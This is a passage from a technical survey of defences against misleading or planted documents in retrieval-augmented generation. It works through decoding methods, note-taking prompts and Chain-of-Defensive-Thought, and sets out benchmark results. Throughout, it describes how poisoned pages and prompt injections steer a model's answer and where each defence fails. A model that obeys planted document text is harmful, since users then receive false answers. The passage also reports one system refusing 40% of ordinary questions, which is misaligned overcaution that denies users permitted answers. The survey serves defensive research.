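The difference in brackets is the documents' effect on the scores, and the weight α sets how much of that effect to keep. The system ignores the documents when α = 0, works as ordinary RAG when α = 1, and exaggerates the documents' effect when α is above 1.

Suppose that each year is a single token and that 1964 and 1972 are the only candidates. From memory, the model gives 1964 a score of 3 and 1972 a score of 1. With D2 and D3 in the prompt, it gives 1964 a score of 2 and 1972 a score of 4.

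| Weight α | Score of 1964 | Score of 1972 | Probability of 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 88% |
| 0.35 | 2.65 | 2.05 | 65% |
| 0.81 | 2.19 | 3.43 | 22% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 12% |
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 5.50 | 2% |

The answer switches at a weight of 0.5, so the defence is only as good as the rule that sets the weight.

Several early rules favoured the documents because their designers worried that models would ignore a correct document and answer from outdated memory. *AdaCAD* (2024) gives the documents more weight the more the two predictions differ. *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024) also favours the documents on tokens where they conflict with the model's memory. *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding* (2024) includes a test that replaces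 the right name in each passage with another and counts the replacement as the correct answer. A method that does well on this test would answer 1972 in the bridge example.

### Adaptive Contrastive Decoding

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts*, set the weight from the model's uncertainty. They measure uncertainty as entropy, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. With *H* for the entropy without the documents and $H^c$ for the entropy with them, the weight is

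$$\alpha = \frac{H}{H + H^c}$$

α rises above 0.5 when the documents make the model more certain and falls below 0.5 when they make it less certain. For example, Llama 2 7B correctly answered without a passage that Moira Kelly voiced Nala in *The Lion King*, but an unhelpful passage led it to answer Whoopi Goldberg. The passage raised the entropy from 2.92 to 5.46, so α was 0.35 and the method restored the right answer. Without a passage, the model could not correctly name the actor who played Ben Stone in *Law and Order*. The right passage lowered the entropy from 6.67 to 1.56, so α was 0.81 and the model took the correct name from the passage.

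Kim and colleagues tested the method with one retrieved Wikipedia passage per question. The table shows strict exact-match scores for Llama 2 7B on "known" questions, which the model could answer without a passage, and "unknown" questions, which it could not. Context-Aware Decoding is an earlier method with a fixed weight, equivalent here to α = 1.5.

| Questions | Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA |
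|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, unhelpful passage | Ordinary RAG | 45.1% | 68.1% | 33.5% |
| Known, unhelpful passage | Context-Aware Decoding | 29.2% | 48.9% | 26.0% |
| Known, unhelpful passage | Adaptive Contrastive Decoding | 76.7% | 88.8% | 54.6% |
| Unknown, correct passage | Ordinary RAG | 47.8% | 68.2% | 74.4% |
| Unknown, correct passage | Context-Aware Decoding | 43.9% | 62.2% | 66.1% |
| Unknown, correct passage | Adaptive Contrastive Decoding | 36.0% | 57.1% | 73.4% |

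The adaptive weight preserves much of the model's existing knowledge, but on two of the three datasets it lowers the score by about 11 points on questions where the model needs the passage. Across all questions, it scored higher than ordinary RAG by 1.5 points on Natural Questions, 4.6 on TriviaQA and 2.8 on PopQA. Every answer takes about twice the computation. Kim and colleagues tested only base models, without instruction training. They warn that an instruction-trained model may open with "According to the given context" when it has a passage and with the answer when it has none. The two sets of scores would then no longer correspond to the same point in the answer.

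All of this concerns passages that don't help. NQ-swap tests false passages by replacing the right answer with a random name of the same type and again counting the replacement as correct. The method scored about as well as ordinary RAG on this test, so it accepted the false answer about as often as a system with no defence.

This is because the formula gives the documents more weight when they make the model more certain, so a planted page gains weight much as it gains rank under CAR. In the two-token example, the model is equally certain with and without the documents, so α is exactly 0.5 and the two years tie. If the planted pages were more emphatic and raised the score of 1972 from 4 to 5, the entropy with documents would fall, α would rise to 0.66, and 1972 would win with a probability of 78%.

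### Intent-Guided Decoding

*When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) makes the weighting depend on the instruction. Its method, Intent-Guided Decoding, has a strict mode for users who want answers from the documents only, such as someone who asks what a contract says and wants its answer even if it is odd. It also has a truth mode for users who want the correct answer and treat the documents as possibly misleading, such as someone who asks when a bridge opened.

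The model makes three predictions. The first comes from the user's full prompt. The second comes from the most relevant snippet of the documents, with an instruction to follow it. The third comes from the model's memory and is averaged over three wordings of the question. The system then works in two stages.

1. It returns the answer from memory outright if the three wordings give consistent answers, the memory answer differs from the snippet's, the model's memory favours its own answer by a factor of at least three, and the full prompt does not favour the snippet's answer.
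2. Otherwise, it adjusts each token's probability:

$$p_{\text{final}} \propto p_{\text{user}} \left(\frac{p_{\text{context}}}{p_{\text{memory}}}\right)^{\lambda}$$

A positive λ moves the answer towards the documents, and a negative λ moves it towards memory. When the predictions from the documents and from memory roughly agree, λ is zero. When they disagree, its sign depends on the mode and on how certain each prediction is. Truth mode starts with a 0.3 probability of trusting the documents, so the document prediction must be more than 2.3 times as certain as the memory prediction (0.7/0.3) to turn λ positive. Strict mode starts at 0.9, so the memory prediction must be more than nine times as certain as the document prediction to turn λ negative.

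The table gives truth-mode accuracy for Qwen2.5-14B. The first three datasets supply a passage with the right answer among distractors, and the other three supply false evidence.

| Dataset | Passage | No documents | Ordinary RAG | Intent-Guided Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KILT-NQ | Correct | 37.2% | 74.2% | 70.8% |
| TriviaQA | Correct | 65.6% | 90.2% | 85.6% |
| SQuAD | Correct | 31.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% |
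| ConflictBank | False | 61.2% | 12.0% | 55.4% |
| NQ-Swap | False | 91.5% | 42.0% | 77.0% |
| CounterFact | False | 92.8% | 36.0% | 89.4% |

Ordinary RAG had the same instruction to be sceptical, so the instruction alone does little. Across all five models, the method gains 13 to 65 points when passages are false and loses 0.6 to 7.2 points when they are correct. For Qwen2.5-14B, the average gain is about 44 points and the average loss is 4.8, so the method would give a net gain on this mixture of questions if more than roughly one question in ten came with a false passage. That rate is high for ordinary errors, but perhaps not for a collection under attack.

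The questions with false passages also suit Intent-Guided Decoding, because the models can answer most of them from memory. Jin and colleagues did not test false passages on the KILT-NQ questions, of which the models answer only 33% to 39% from memory. Nearly all of the recovery depends on memory. In 14 of the 15 combinations of model and false-passage dataset, the method scored below the same model with no documents.

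Strict mode works as intended, but it makes the model easier to deceive. On NQ-Swap, it raised the share of Qwen2.5-14B's answers that followed the false passage from 63% to 81%. Many companies give their chatbots a strict-mode instruction by telling them to answer only from the supplied files, so this method would help an attacker who had planted a file.

### Astute RAG: reconciling the two in writing

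Changing token scores requires access to them, which many commercial services restrict. *Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison using only prompts.

1. The model writes a passage from its own knowledge about the question. It may write none if it has nothing reliable to add.
2. The system puts this passage with the retrieved ones and labels each as internal or external. The model groups the passages that agree, separates those that conflict and drops the irrelevant ones.
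3. The model proposes an answer for each group, compares the groups' reliability and picks one answer.

In the bridge example, a model that has memorised 1964 as the answer would write a passage that joins D1 and D4, and the group for 1964 would then have three members against two for 1972. This would break the tie, which ReliabilityRAG needed source rankings to do. A model with no stored information about the bridge should write nothing, and the tie would remain.

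*Astute RAG* tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,000 questions, with and without ten passages per question from Google Search. The two answers conflicted on 19.2% of the questions. In these conflicts, the answer from memory was right 47.4% of the time and the answer from the passages 52.6%. Always trusting one side would therefore be wrong in about half of the conflicts, while a perfect judge could add about nine percentage points to the accuracy of ordinary RAG (47.4% of 19.2%).

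The paper reports that Astute RAG was the only method tested to match or beat the model's accuracy without documents when every retrieved passage was unhelpful. A defence that falls short of this leaves the user worse off in that case than no retrieval. But Wang, Prasad and colleagues found that Astute RAG trailed their own method, MADAM-RAG, by 11.4 points on AmbigDocs, a set of ambiguous questions with several valid answers, and by 13.1 points on FaithEval. The gap on AmbigDocs may arise because Astute RAG picks one group, which discards valid answers along with false ones.

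### Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding

A company's internal figures are in no model's training data, so the documents have to be compared with each other. Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, adapt contrastive decoding to this case. Their method gives each document *i* two scores between 0 and 1:

- Document confidence $q_i$ comes from asking the model whether the document contains enough information to answer the question. It is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".
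- Token confidence $c_{i,t}$ is high when the model, reading only that document, concentrates its prediction for the next token on a few candidates. The system recomputes it at every token.

The system adds the two scores, finds the documents with the highest total ($i^+$) and the lowest ($i^-$), and uses the gap between the totals, $\epsilon_t$, as the weight:

$$z_t = z_t^{\text{full}} + \epsilon_t\,\big(z_t^{i^+} - z_t^{i^-}\big)$$

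Here $z_t^{\text{full}}$ are the scores with all documents in the prompt. If the best document has a total of 1.7 and the worst 0.6, the system adds 1.1 times the difference between their scores.

Li and colleagues also built a test set, DRQA, of 568 questions about invented company facts. Each question comes with five documents: one correct, one false, one outdated and two irrelevant. A version with ten documents adds one false, one outdated and three irrelevant ones. Without documents, all three models scored 0%, as intended.

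| Model | Ordinary RAG, 5 documents | Dual-Confidence, 5 documents | Ordinary RAG, 10 documents | Dual-Confidence, 10 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 11.4% | 16.7% | 7.4% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17.8% | 21.5% | 10.6% | 13.0% |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 15.0% | 20.3% | 10.9% | 12.3% |

The method helps every time, but even the best result leaves almost four answers in five wrong. Three of the five documents give a value, so choosing one of those three at random would find the right document a third of the time. The scores are low partly because only a single sentence is marked, and a sentence that merely reports a discrepancy counts as wrong. In one published example, ordinary RAG and four other methods all began by noting that the documents disagreed, while Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding gave an answer. Some of its advantage may therefore come from giving a value more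 often, which isn't always what a user wants when documents conflict.

On four standard datasets without deliberate conflicts, the gain was at most 1.7 points. Using token confidence alone, Qwen3.5-2B scored 10.4% on DRQA with five documents, below ordinary RAG. Li and colleagues say this happens because a misleading document can still produce a confident prediction. Document confidence alone did about as well as the full method, but it measures whether a document answers the question, not whether the answer is true. D1 and D2 both state an opening year and would both score high, so the system could easily pick D2 as its best document.

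DRQA also contains clues that an attacker would avoid. Its false documents contain hedges such as "pretty sure", and its outdated ones carry an earlier date. The method is also slow, because the model must process every document separately at each token. With Qwen3.5-2B, DRQA took 20 minutes instead of 5 for five documents, and 38 minutes instead of 8 for ten.

### ReFilter: a gate for each token

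A false year may take up one token in an otherwise accurate page, which is an argument for weighting tokens instead of whole documents. Chen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *ReFilter*, do this inside the model, as CrAM does with attention, but they keep the retrieved text out of the prompt altogether. A separate encoder turns each retrieved token *j* into a vector $C_j$. A small trained gate compares it with *h*, the model's internal state after reading the question:

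$$\gamma_j = \sigma\big(W^\top [C_j; h] + a\big)$$

The function σ keeps the gate $\gamma_j$ between 0 and 1, and *W* and *a* are learned. The system multiplies each token's vector by its gate and by a learned weight for its position, adds the results, normalises the sum and feeds it into one of the model's last layers. Training rewards correct answers and penalises open gates, so the gate should open only for tokens that help. The language model itself does not change.

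Chen and colleagues trained the filter on each of four question sets and tested it on held-out questions from the same set. With the filter, four models had average F1 scores (a measure of word overlap with the reference answer) 1.9 to 6.6 points higher than with ordinary RAG. When the filter was trained on general data instead, the advantage disappeared for two of the four models. Qwen2.5-14B scored 34.2 with the filter and 34.3 with ordinary RAG, and Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.7 and 26.0. The filter seems to depend a good deal on training data that resembles the test questions.

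The robustness test replaced 33% and then 66% of the retrieved text with irrelevant passages from medical Wikipedia articles. ReFilter's scores fell less than those of the other methods. This is evidence that ReFilter resists plainly irrelevant text, which is probably the least harmful kind, and medical text is easy to recognise as irrelevant to a general question. The test included no false statements about the right subject. In D2, "1972" is the sort of token that answers the question, so a gate trained on clean documents would be unlikely to close on it. ReFilter was slower than ordinary RAG on single questions, at 280 milliseconds against 212, but faster in batches of 64, at 129 milliseconds per question against 159.

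### Checking documents against missing knowledge

The methods that rely on memory face a circularity objection:

1. Retrieval is needed for questions that the model cannot answer from memory.
2. On those questions, the model has no correct answer to compare a document with.
3. Memory is therefore weakest as a check where retrieval is needed most.

Systems retrieve documents even for questions that the model could have answered alone. With an unhelpful passage, Llama 2 7B kept only 45% of the Natural Questions answers that it already knew. Adaptive Contrastive Decoding prevents many of these losses, and preventing them may be the main practical benefit of this family of methods.

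The claim that the model has nothing to compare fits the evidence well. Intent-Guided Decoding almost never did better than memory alone when the passages were false. Kim and colleagues also ran their method with a perfect weight, 1 for every correct passage and 0 for every unhelpful one. Across four models and three datasets, the score changed by −0.5 to +3.7 points. Even a system that rejects every unhelpful passage gains little if the model's memory lacks the answer.

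A partial exception arises when the model knows something relevant but not the answer. It might not know when the bridge opened but have learned that a storm damaged it in 1968, which rules out 1972. Contrastive decoding would use this fact only if it happened to affect the scores of the two years. Astute RAG could do better, since the model might mention the storm in the passage it generates and detect the contradiction when it groups the passages. This seems plausible for well-documented subjects. The conclusion still holds for private, recent or obscure facts, and an attacker who chooses the question can choose one about those.

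### Uncertainty as the signal to defer

The model doesn't need to have every answer in memory for these methods to work, but its confidence must be well calibrated, so that it relies on memory for familiar facts and defers to the documents for the rest. The results for unknown questions suggest that its confidence is often poorly calibrated. Adaptive Contrastive Decoding should have deferred to the correct passage on all of them, but on Natural Questions it answered 36% correctly, compared with 48% for ordinary RAG, because the model sometimes had too much confidence in a wrong answer.

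Perfect calibration wouldn't solve the problem either. An uncertain model that defers to a document accepts its claims, whether or not they are true. With α near 1, the system is ordinary RAG again. Deferring when uncertain keeps a model from rejecting good documents out of ignorance, but it offers no protection against bad ones.

Outdated knowledge is harder still, because the model is confident and was once right. *AdaCAD* uses the example of how often France has hosted the Olympics. A model trained before the 2024 Paris Games may confidently answer two, and a newer document will contradict it. A planted page creates the same conflict if it gives 1972 when the model confidently answers 1964. If the scores are the same in both cases, any rule that uses only the scores must make the same choice in both. A rule that favours memory rejects the Olympic update along with the planted page, and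 a rule that favours documents, such as *AdaCAD*'s, accepts both.

Intent-Guided Decoding in truth mode tends to favour the model's memory over the document, and its first stage is most likely to act when the model gives the same answer however the question is worded. A model that confidently remembers an outdated fact will often answer this consistently. The method also requires that the full prompt not favour the document's answer, which offers some protection because a clearly dated and convincing update may lead the model to favour that answer. The tests can't show how often this protection works, because every false-passage dataset counts the original answer as the truth and so leaves out newer facts that memory would wrongly reject.

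Updated information may be at a disadvantage even without such a defence. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) cites earlier work which found that models tend to stick with what they have memorised when they receive evidence both for and against it. Search results about a recent change are often mixed in this way, with one new page among several old ones.

Distinguishing the two cases requires information other than the scores. A system could separate questions whose answers can change, such as how many times a country has hosted the Olympics, from those whose answers cannot, such as the year a bridge opened. For answers that can change, it could give the model's memory less weight when a document is newer than the training data. This would probably handle the Olympic example, but it would also make answers about anything recent easy to manipulate, because an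 attacker can put any date on a false page.

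## Prompting the model to assess documents before it answers

Token scores don't show when someone wrote a document, which bridge it describes or whether it explains an error in another document. A model can use such details if it writes an assessment of the documents before it answers. This is a form of chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The technique dates from 2022, when researchers found that models solved complex problems better after seeing examples with the steps written out.

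Written steps can change the answer because a language model chooses each token based on all the text before it, including text it has already written. If the model writes that D5 describes a different bridge, that sentence influences the answer.

### Free reasoning and prescribed notes

A prompt can leave the steps to the model or prescribe them. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Note*, compared the two approaches. Their prompt for free reasoning was "Think step by step to answer the question." Their prescribed version had five instructions, in outline:

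1. Read the question and five Wikipedia passages.
2. Write notes that summarise the key points of the passages.
3. Discuss how relevant the passages are to the question.
4. If some passages are relevant, answer briefly from them.
5. If no passage is relevant, answer without considering them.

A model that reasons freely may go straight to the passage that seems to answer the question and never mention the others. If the prompt requires a note on each passage, the model is more likely to mention any contradiction before it answers.

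Given a question and documents $d_1, \dots, d_k$, the model generates one note per document and then the answer *y*:

$$[\,y_{d_1}, \dots, y_{d_k},\, y\,]$$

The notes lead to one of three outcomes. The examples come from the paper.

| What the documents offer | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | Answers from the documents | One passage gives 1 June 2018 as the US release date of *Deadpool 2*. Another explains that the studio had planned that date but released the film on 18 May. The model answers 18 May. |
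| Useful context | Combines the context with its parametric knowledge | The question is who wrote "When I Was 17". A passage shows that the song's real title is "It Was a Very Good Year", and the model supplies the writer, Ervin Drake, from memory. |
| Nothing useful | Answers from memory if it can, and otherwise answers "unknown" | No passage gives a release date for a fourth *Divergent* film, and the model doesn't know one. |

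Because all the documents share one prompt, the model can combine information from them, which it can't do when it answers from each document separately. One test question was which language the first winner of the Jnanpith Award, an Indian literary prize, wrote in. One passage named the winner and another gave his language. Plain RAG answered with the winner's name, while the model that wrote notes correctly answered Malayalam. However, a planted document can again affect how the model reads the others.

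Yu and colleagues describe the notes as a way to identify the most reliable information and resolve conflicts, but their prompt has the model assess only relevance. The *Deadpool 2* conflict was easy to resolve because one passage explained why the other was wrong. A planted document comes with no such explanation, and it is relevant to the question, so a note about relevance would not flag it as false.

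### How much the notes help

For GPT-4, Yu and colleagues changed only the prompt. The table shows accuracy by loose matching. WebQ is a set of questions from Google's search suggestions.

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 54.0% | 74.2% | 56.2% | 61.5% |
| Documents, direct answer | 61.8% | 70.6% | 56.8% | 63.1% |
| Documents, free reasoning | 63.6% | 71.2% | 58.4% | 64.4% |
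| Documents, notes | 63.8% | 74.6% | 58.8% | 65.7% |

Notes scored 1.3 points higher than free reasoning on average, and nearly all of that gain comes from TriviaQA. The differences of 0.2 and 0.4 points on the other two datasets could easily be due to chance. On TriviaQA, the documents had lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 3.6 points, even though the retriever found a relevant passage for about 90% of the questions. The notes reversed this loss but raised accuracy barely above its level without documents. Loose matching may also favour longer responses, which have more chances to contain the right answer.

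The larger and better-known gain is for a fine-tuned model. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 write notes for 10,000 training questions from Natural Questions and trained Llama 2 7B to produce the same kind of notes. They compared it with a Llama 2 7B trained on the same questions to answer directly. They tested both models on sets of five passages, varying the share of bad ones. The bad passages came from the retriever's results, so they were mostly distractors. The table gives exact match, averaged over the same three datasets.

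| Share of bad passages | Direct answer | Notes | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 2.7 |
| 20% | 63.0% | 65.7% | 2.8 |
| 40% | 61.2% | 63.3% | 2.1 |
| 60% | 59.0% | 61.2% | 2.2 |
| 80% | 54.5% | 57.7% | 3.2 |
| 100% | 39.7% | 47.7% | 7.9 |

Notes helped about as much when at least one good passage remained as when no passages were bad. The gain rose to 7.9 points only when every passage was bad. The right answer then had to come from memory, so the notes seem to have helped mainly by letting the model ignore the passages. Yu and colleagues report that the model still did slightly worse than one trained to answer without documents.

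The results for "unknown" answers are less impressive. On recent questions from RealtimeQA, which Llama 2 could not have seen in training, notes raised the share of refusals from 6.1% to 13.0%. The paper's text gives the increase as 10.5 points, but its table shows 6.9. The model with notes still tried to answer 87% of the questions, and its exact match score across all questions was 15.7%.

Writing notes also makes answering about twenty times slower, at an average of 12.02 seconds per question instead of 0.61. Yu and colleagues therefore trained another model with notes half the time, then had it answer without writing any. It was as fast as the model without notes, and nearly matched the model with notes when at least some passages were good. With only bad passages, it scored 36.3% on Natural Questions, compared with 41.8% for written notes and 34.3% for ordinary training. Training on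 notes therefore does not seem to fully replace writing them when all the passages are bad, which is when notes help most. *Chain-of-Note* used models that are now old, and later methods such as *EviNote-RAG* (2025) train note-taking directly by rewarding notes that support the answer.

### Notes on the bridge documents

Suppose the prompt contains the text of the five bridge documents but not their sources. The question names the town where the bridge stands, and D5 names a different town. The following notes are an invented example of what a model might write when it follows the *Chain-of-Note* instructions.

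| Document | Note | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| D2 | Gives 1972 as the year the bridge opened. | Yes |
| D3 | Also gives 1972, in much the same words as D2. | Yes |
| D5 | Gives 1951, but for a bridge of the same name in another town. | No |
| D1 | Gives 1964 as the year the bridge opened. | Yes |
| D4 | Describes the opening ceremony in 1964. | Yes |

Writing notes lets the model catch D5. Notes work best on this kind of error, because the evidence is in the document. In a similar example from *Chain-of-Note*, the question was who performed "It Must Have Been Love". Plain RAG answered Labi Siffre, whose song is called "It Must Be Love". The model with notes recognised that one passage was about a different song and correctly answered Roxette. If D5 didn't name its town, a note on it would probably miss the error.

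Without D5, two documents support each year. If the model treats D3 as a copy and ignores it, 1964 leads by two to one. But the attacker can reword D3, and the model might just as well treat D4 as a copy of D1. Nothing in the text of D2 shows that its year is false. A vivid description of a ceremony might make D4 more convincing, but an attacker can invent one too.

If the documents came with source names, the model could note that D1 is a government record, D4 is a newspaper report, D2 is a blog that cites no evidence, and D3 is a user post that repeats the blog. Those notes would be a good reason to answer 1964, provided the names are genuine. Without source names, the model would need information about the bridge from its training.

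Notes can catch other errors if the text contains a clue. A planned opening year in a 1962 brochure is easy to recognise as a plan if the passage still includes the brochure's date. A guidebook that misprints 1964 as 1946 may also mention that construction began in 1960, which contradicts the misprint. A page that contains an instruction to answer "1972" is suspicious because an ordinary page about a bridge wouldn't include one. A careful attacker who only wants to plant a false date will leave out such clues.

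With a two-to-two tie and no other evidence, the model could reasonably answer "unknown" or report both years. But many models rarely decline to answer even when the prompt allows it. Schuster gave 13 open models two contradictory tables about an invented person or thing, with no source for either. The answer options included "Can't be answered", but only one model gave it more than half of the probability on average, and eight gave it less than 10%. The models had to choose immediately, and writing notes first might make them more cautious.

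### Chain-of-Defensive-Thought

In *Chain-of-Defensive-Thought*, Wang, Hosseini and Feizi (2025) number the documents and instruct the model to identify the relevant ones, then the most reliable of these, and to answer from those alone. The prompt includes worked examples, each with a short written reason before the answer. The method requires no training, so it also works with commercial models that a company can use but not retrain.

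Only one of the five worked examples contains a false document. Its question is which number follows 1, 4, 6, 8, 9 in a code sequence. One document continues the sequence with 11, two continue it with 10, and another is about who created the code. The sample reasoning identifies the three documents that give the sequence as relevant and the two that agree on 10 as reliable, then answers 10.

Wang and colleagues tested 18 models, six of them commercial, on 100 questions from each of Natural Questions and RealtimeQA. They paired each question with ten passages from Google Search and corrupted the last passage, either with a prompt injection or with a false statement of the kind used in *PoisonedRAG*. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy, with the attack success rate in brackets.

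| Dataset | Prompt | No corruption | Prompt injection | False statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Standard | 60% | 3% (91%) | 49% (9%) |
| Natural Questions | Defensive | 63% | 50% (20%) | 58% (10%) |
| RealtimeQA | Standard | 66% | 10% (87%) | 39% (47%) |
| RealtimeQA | Defensive | 69% | 52% (30%) | 55% (30%) |

The defensive prompt helps greatly against prompt injection. When one passage out of ten was corrupted, accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 60% to 3% with the standard prompt, while accuracy was 50% with the defensive prompt. With 100 questions, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points, so there is little doubt that the gain is real.

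The defence is weaker against false statements. On Natural Questions, the attack success rate against GPT-4o was 9% with the standard prompt and 10% with the defensive one, and the nine-point gain in accuracy could be due to chance. The result on RealtimeQA is better, perhaps because the standard prompt left more room for improvement. Averaged over all 18 models and both datasets, the defensive prompt raised accuracy by 25.2 points under prompt injection and 12.2 points under false statements. Without an attack, accuracy rose by 1.3 points, so the defence seems to do no harm on clean documents.

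Some models gained little or nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already resisted prompt injection well, with 60% accuracy on Natural Questions, and the defensive prompt raised this only to 63%. Phi-3.5-mini, a small open model, remained very vulnerable to false statements on RealtimeQA. Its accuracy rose from 9% to 14%, and the attack success rate fell only from 86% to 85%.

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the success rate of prompt injections on Natural Questions rose from 12% to 34%, although accuracy also rose, from 63% to 66%. Part of the rise in attack success may be an artefact of loose matching, which can count a response as a successful attack even when it rejects the attacker's claim.

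The experiments compare the whole defensive prompt with the standard one. The defensive prompt adds an instruction, document numbers, a worked example with a conflict and written reasons, so we can't tell how much the written reasoning contributes by itself. The published reasons add only two or three sentences, far less than a separate note on each of ten documents, though the worked examples also lengthen the prompt.

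### What reliability rests on when no source is named

The passages in these tests came without named sources, so the model needed another basis for judging which documents were reliable. The prompt defines the most reliable context as "the context supported by the majority of others", so the defence is largely a majority vote among the documents, which the model carries out in its written reasoning.

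In both published examples of its reasoning, GPT-4o followed the passages that roughly agreed with each other and rejected the planted one. The first question was how long the Great Pyramid took to build, and the planted passage contained an instruction to answer "10-year period". GPT-4o named six passages that gave about the same duration and answered 20 years. In the second example, four passages put the number of books used to train AI systems near 200,000, while the planted one gave 1.5 million. GPT-4o chose the four.

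A majority rule suits a test with one corrupted passage out of ten. It would probably fail against the five planted texts per question that *PoisonedRAG* uses, unless the model recognised them in some other way. In the bridge example, the rule gives a tie between 1964 and 1972, and one more copy of D2 would make 1972 the "reliable" answer. Wang and colleagues did not test cases where several planted passages agree.

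*Cordon-MAS* (2026) makes the assessment stricter but still relies on agreement. It gives the work to four copies of a model. One extracts claims from the documents, another audits them, a third decides whether the approved claims are sufficient, and the last writes the answer without ever seeing the documents. The auditor may not use its own knowledge of the world. A claim's risk is

$$R = I\,(1 - S)$$

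where *I* is the claim's influence on the answer and *S* is the share of claims about the same subject in other documents that agree with it. The system rejects a claim if *R* is above 0.65.

Once the system sets D5 aside, each of the four remaining bridge documents agrees with one of the other three, so *S* is 1/3 for all of them. If the claims also have similar influence, the system will approve both years or neither. It might then refuse to answer, which is better than answering 1972, but it has no basis for choosing 1964.

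The audit reduces successful attacks in tests where it has more to compare. Averaged over five datasets, attacks succeeded 5.8% of the time against the full system and 40.6% without the auditor. However, the auditor's published prompt includes a place for "clean reference claims". If the tests filled it with claims already known to be clean, the auditor had help that a real system would not have.

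The full system also refused 40% of questions when there were no planted texts. Its answers to the rest were more accurate than plain RAG's, but it answered about 49% of all questions correctly, compared with 53% for plain RAG. A set of 50 questions with planted texts took 26 to 41 minutes, or roughly 30 to 50 seconds per question. Such delays and refusals might be acceptable for medical or legal research but probably not for an ordinary search tool.

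A document's wording is a poor substitute for knowing its source. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) found that planted texts succeed more often when they claim authority, so a model that treats an official tone as evidence of reliability will end up trusting planted texts.

The repetition effect that Schuster found can outweigh the sources named in the prompt. In the tests, a government source contradicted a claim from social media. The models' preference moved towards the social-media claim by 34 points of probability on average when two different accounts made it in separate tables, by 30 when the second table repeated the first under the same account name, and by only 6 when both accounts appeared above a single table. Repeating the text therefore affected the models much more than adding a source did, so a copy such as D3 is nearly as useful to an attacker as a second source.

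Schuster also told the models to identify which sources supported each answer, assess their credibility and ignore mere repetition. This weakened the effect, but in most cases it didn't restore the original preference for the more credible source. The models picked an option without writing reasoning, so a written assessment might have worked better. However, when asked directly which of two sources was more credible, models significantly contradicted their own behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons. A model could therefore write that one source is more reliable and still follow the other.

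If the documents can't settle the question, the system can look for more evidence. *Socrates-RAG* (2026) treats the competing answers as hypotheses and searches for a record that would distinguish them. For the bridge, that might be the construction contract or a report of the first toll collected. This addresses the tie more directly than analysing the same five documents further, though the attacker may have planted a false record among the new sources too.

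### Passage Injection

Many newer models, called reasoning models, write a chain of thought without being asked, placing it between special markers before the answer. In ordinary RAG, the documents are in the prompt. *Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Ni and colleagues, 2025) introduces Passage Injection, which puts them inside the reasoning instead.

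They argue that reasoning models have learned to find and correct mistakes in their own reasoning, so a model may check documents in the same way if they appear there. They also cite earlier work in which models paid more attention to their own reasoning than to the prompt.

Tang and colleagues can't insert the documents into the model's reasoning without also inserting an instruction on how to use them, so they ran a comparison that put only the instruction in the reasoning and left the documents in the prompt. The table gives the average F1 score over four question sets. A word-matching retriever supplied five Wikipedia passages for each question.

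| Model | No documents | Documents in the prompt | Only the instruction in the reasoning | Documents in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 27.4 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.9 | 36.3 | 40.2 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31.5 | 40.6 | 39.8 | 43.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 30.2 | 42.6 | 43.6 | 43.8 |

Passage Injection had the highest average for every model. For the two smaller Qwen models, however, the instruction alone produced more than three quarters of the gain. The position of the documents clearly mattered more than the instruction only for Qwen3-32B. The DeepSeek model, which learned to reason by imitating a larger model, gained just 1.2 points. Tang and colleagues suggest that models trained this way may be less able to correct their own errors.

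They also tested two kinds of bad documents separately. Each question came with either three unrelated passages (random noise) or a passage in which the right answer had been replaced with a random name of the same type (misleading noise). Passage Injection did better than ordinary RAG on both kinds with every size of Qwen3, especially on misleading passages. The gains were again smaller for the DeepSeek model. The two methods scored about the same when given only correct passages, except that Passage Injection did better with Qwen3-8B. The improvement on ordinary retrieved passages therefore probably comes mostly from resisting bad ones.

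The result for misleading passages is encouraging, but it depends on what the model already knows. In the published example, a passage places Northern Ireland in the United States, and the model corrects this to the United Kingdom, a fact almost any model knows. The misleading passage was the only document for each question, so the model could reject it only from memory or by noticing something odd in the text. If D2 and D3 concern a bridge the model has never heard of, assessing them in its written reasoning gives it no new evidence about the year.

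Unlike notes, Passage Injection shortens the output. Qwen3-32B's average output fell from 2,267 to 1,199 characters on ComplexWebQuestions, whose questions require several facts, and from 1,760 to 787 on PopQA. Tang and colleagues think the documents keep the model from reasoning longer than necessary.

The method requires control over the text of the model's reasoning, which is straightforward with an open model, but many commercial services don't offer it. It may also carry a security risk, because a command placed inside the model's reasoning could be harder for the model to distinguish from its own text. Tang and colleagues did not test prompt injections.

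## Training models to reason from the right passages

A small model prompted to assess the documents in writing may do so poorly. In *RankCoT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B write out its reasoning about the retrieved passages and then answer from that text alone. It averaged 41.2 over six question sets, compared with 42.2 when it answered directly from the passages.

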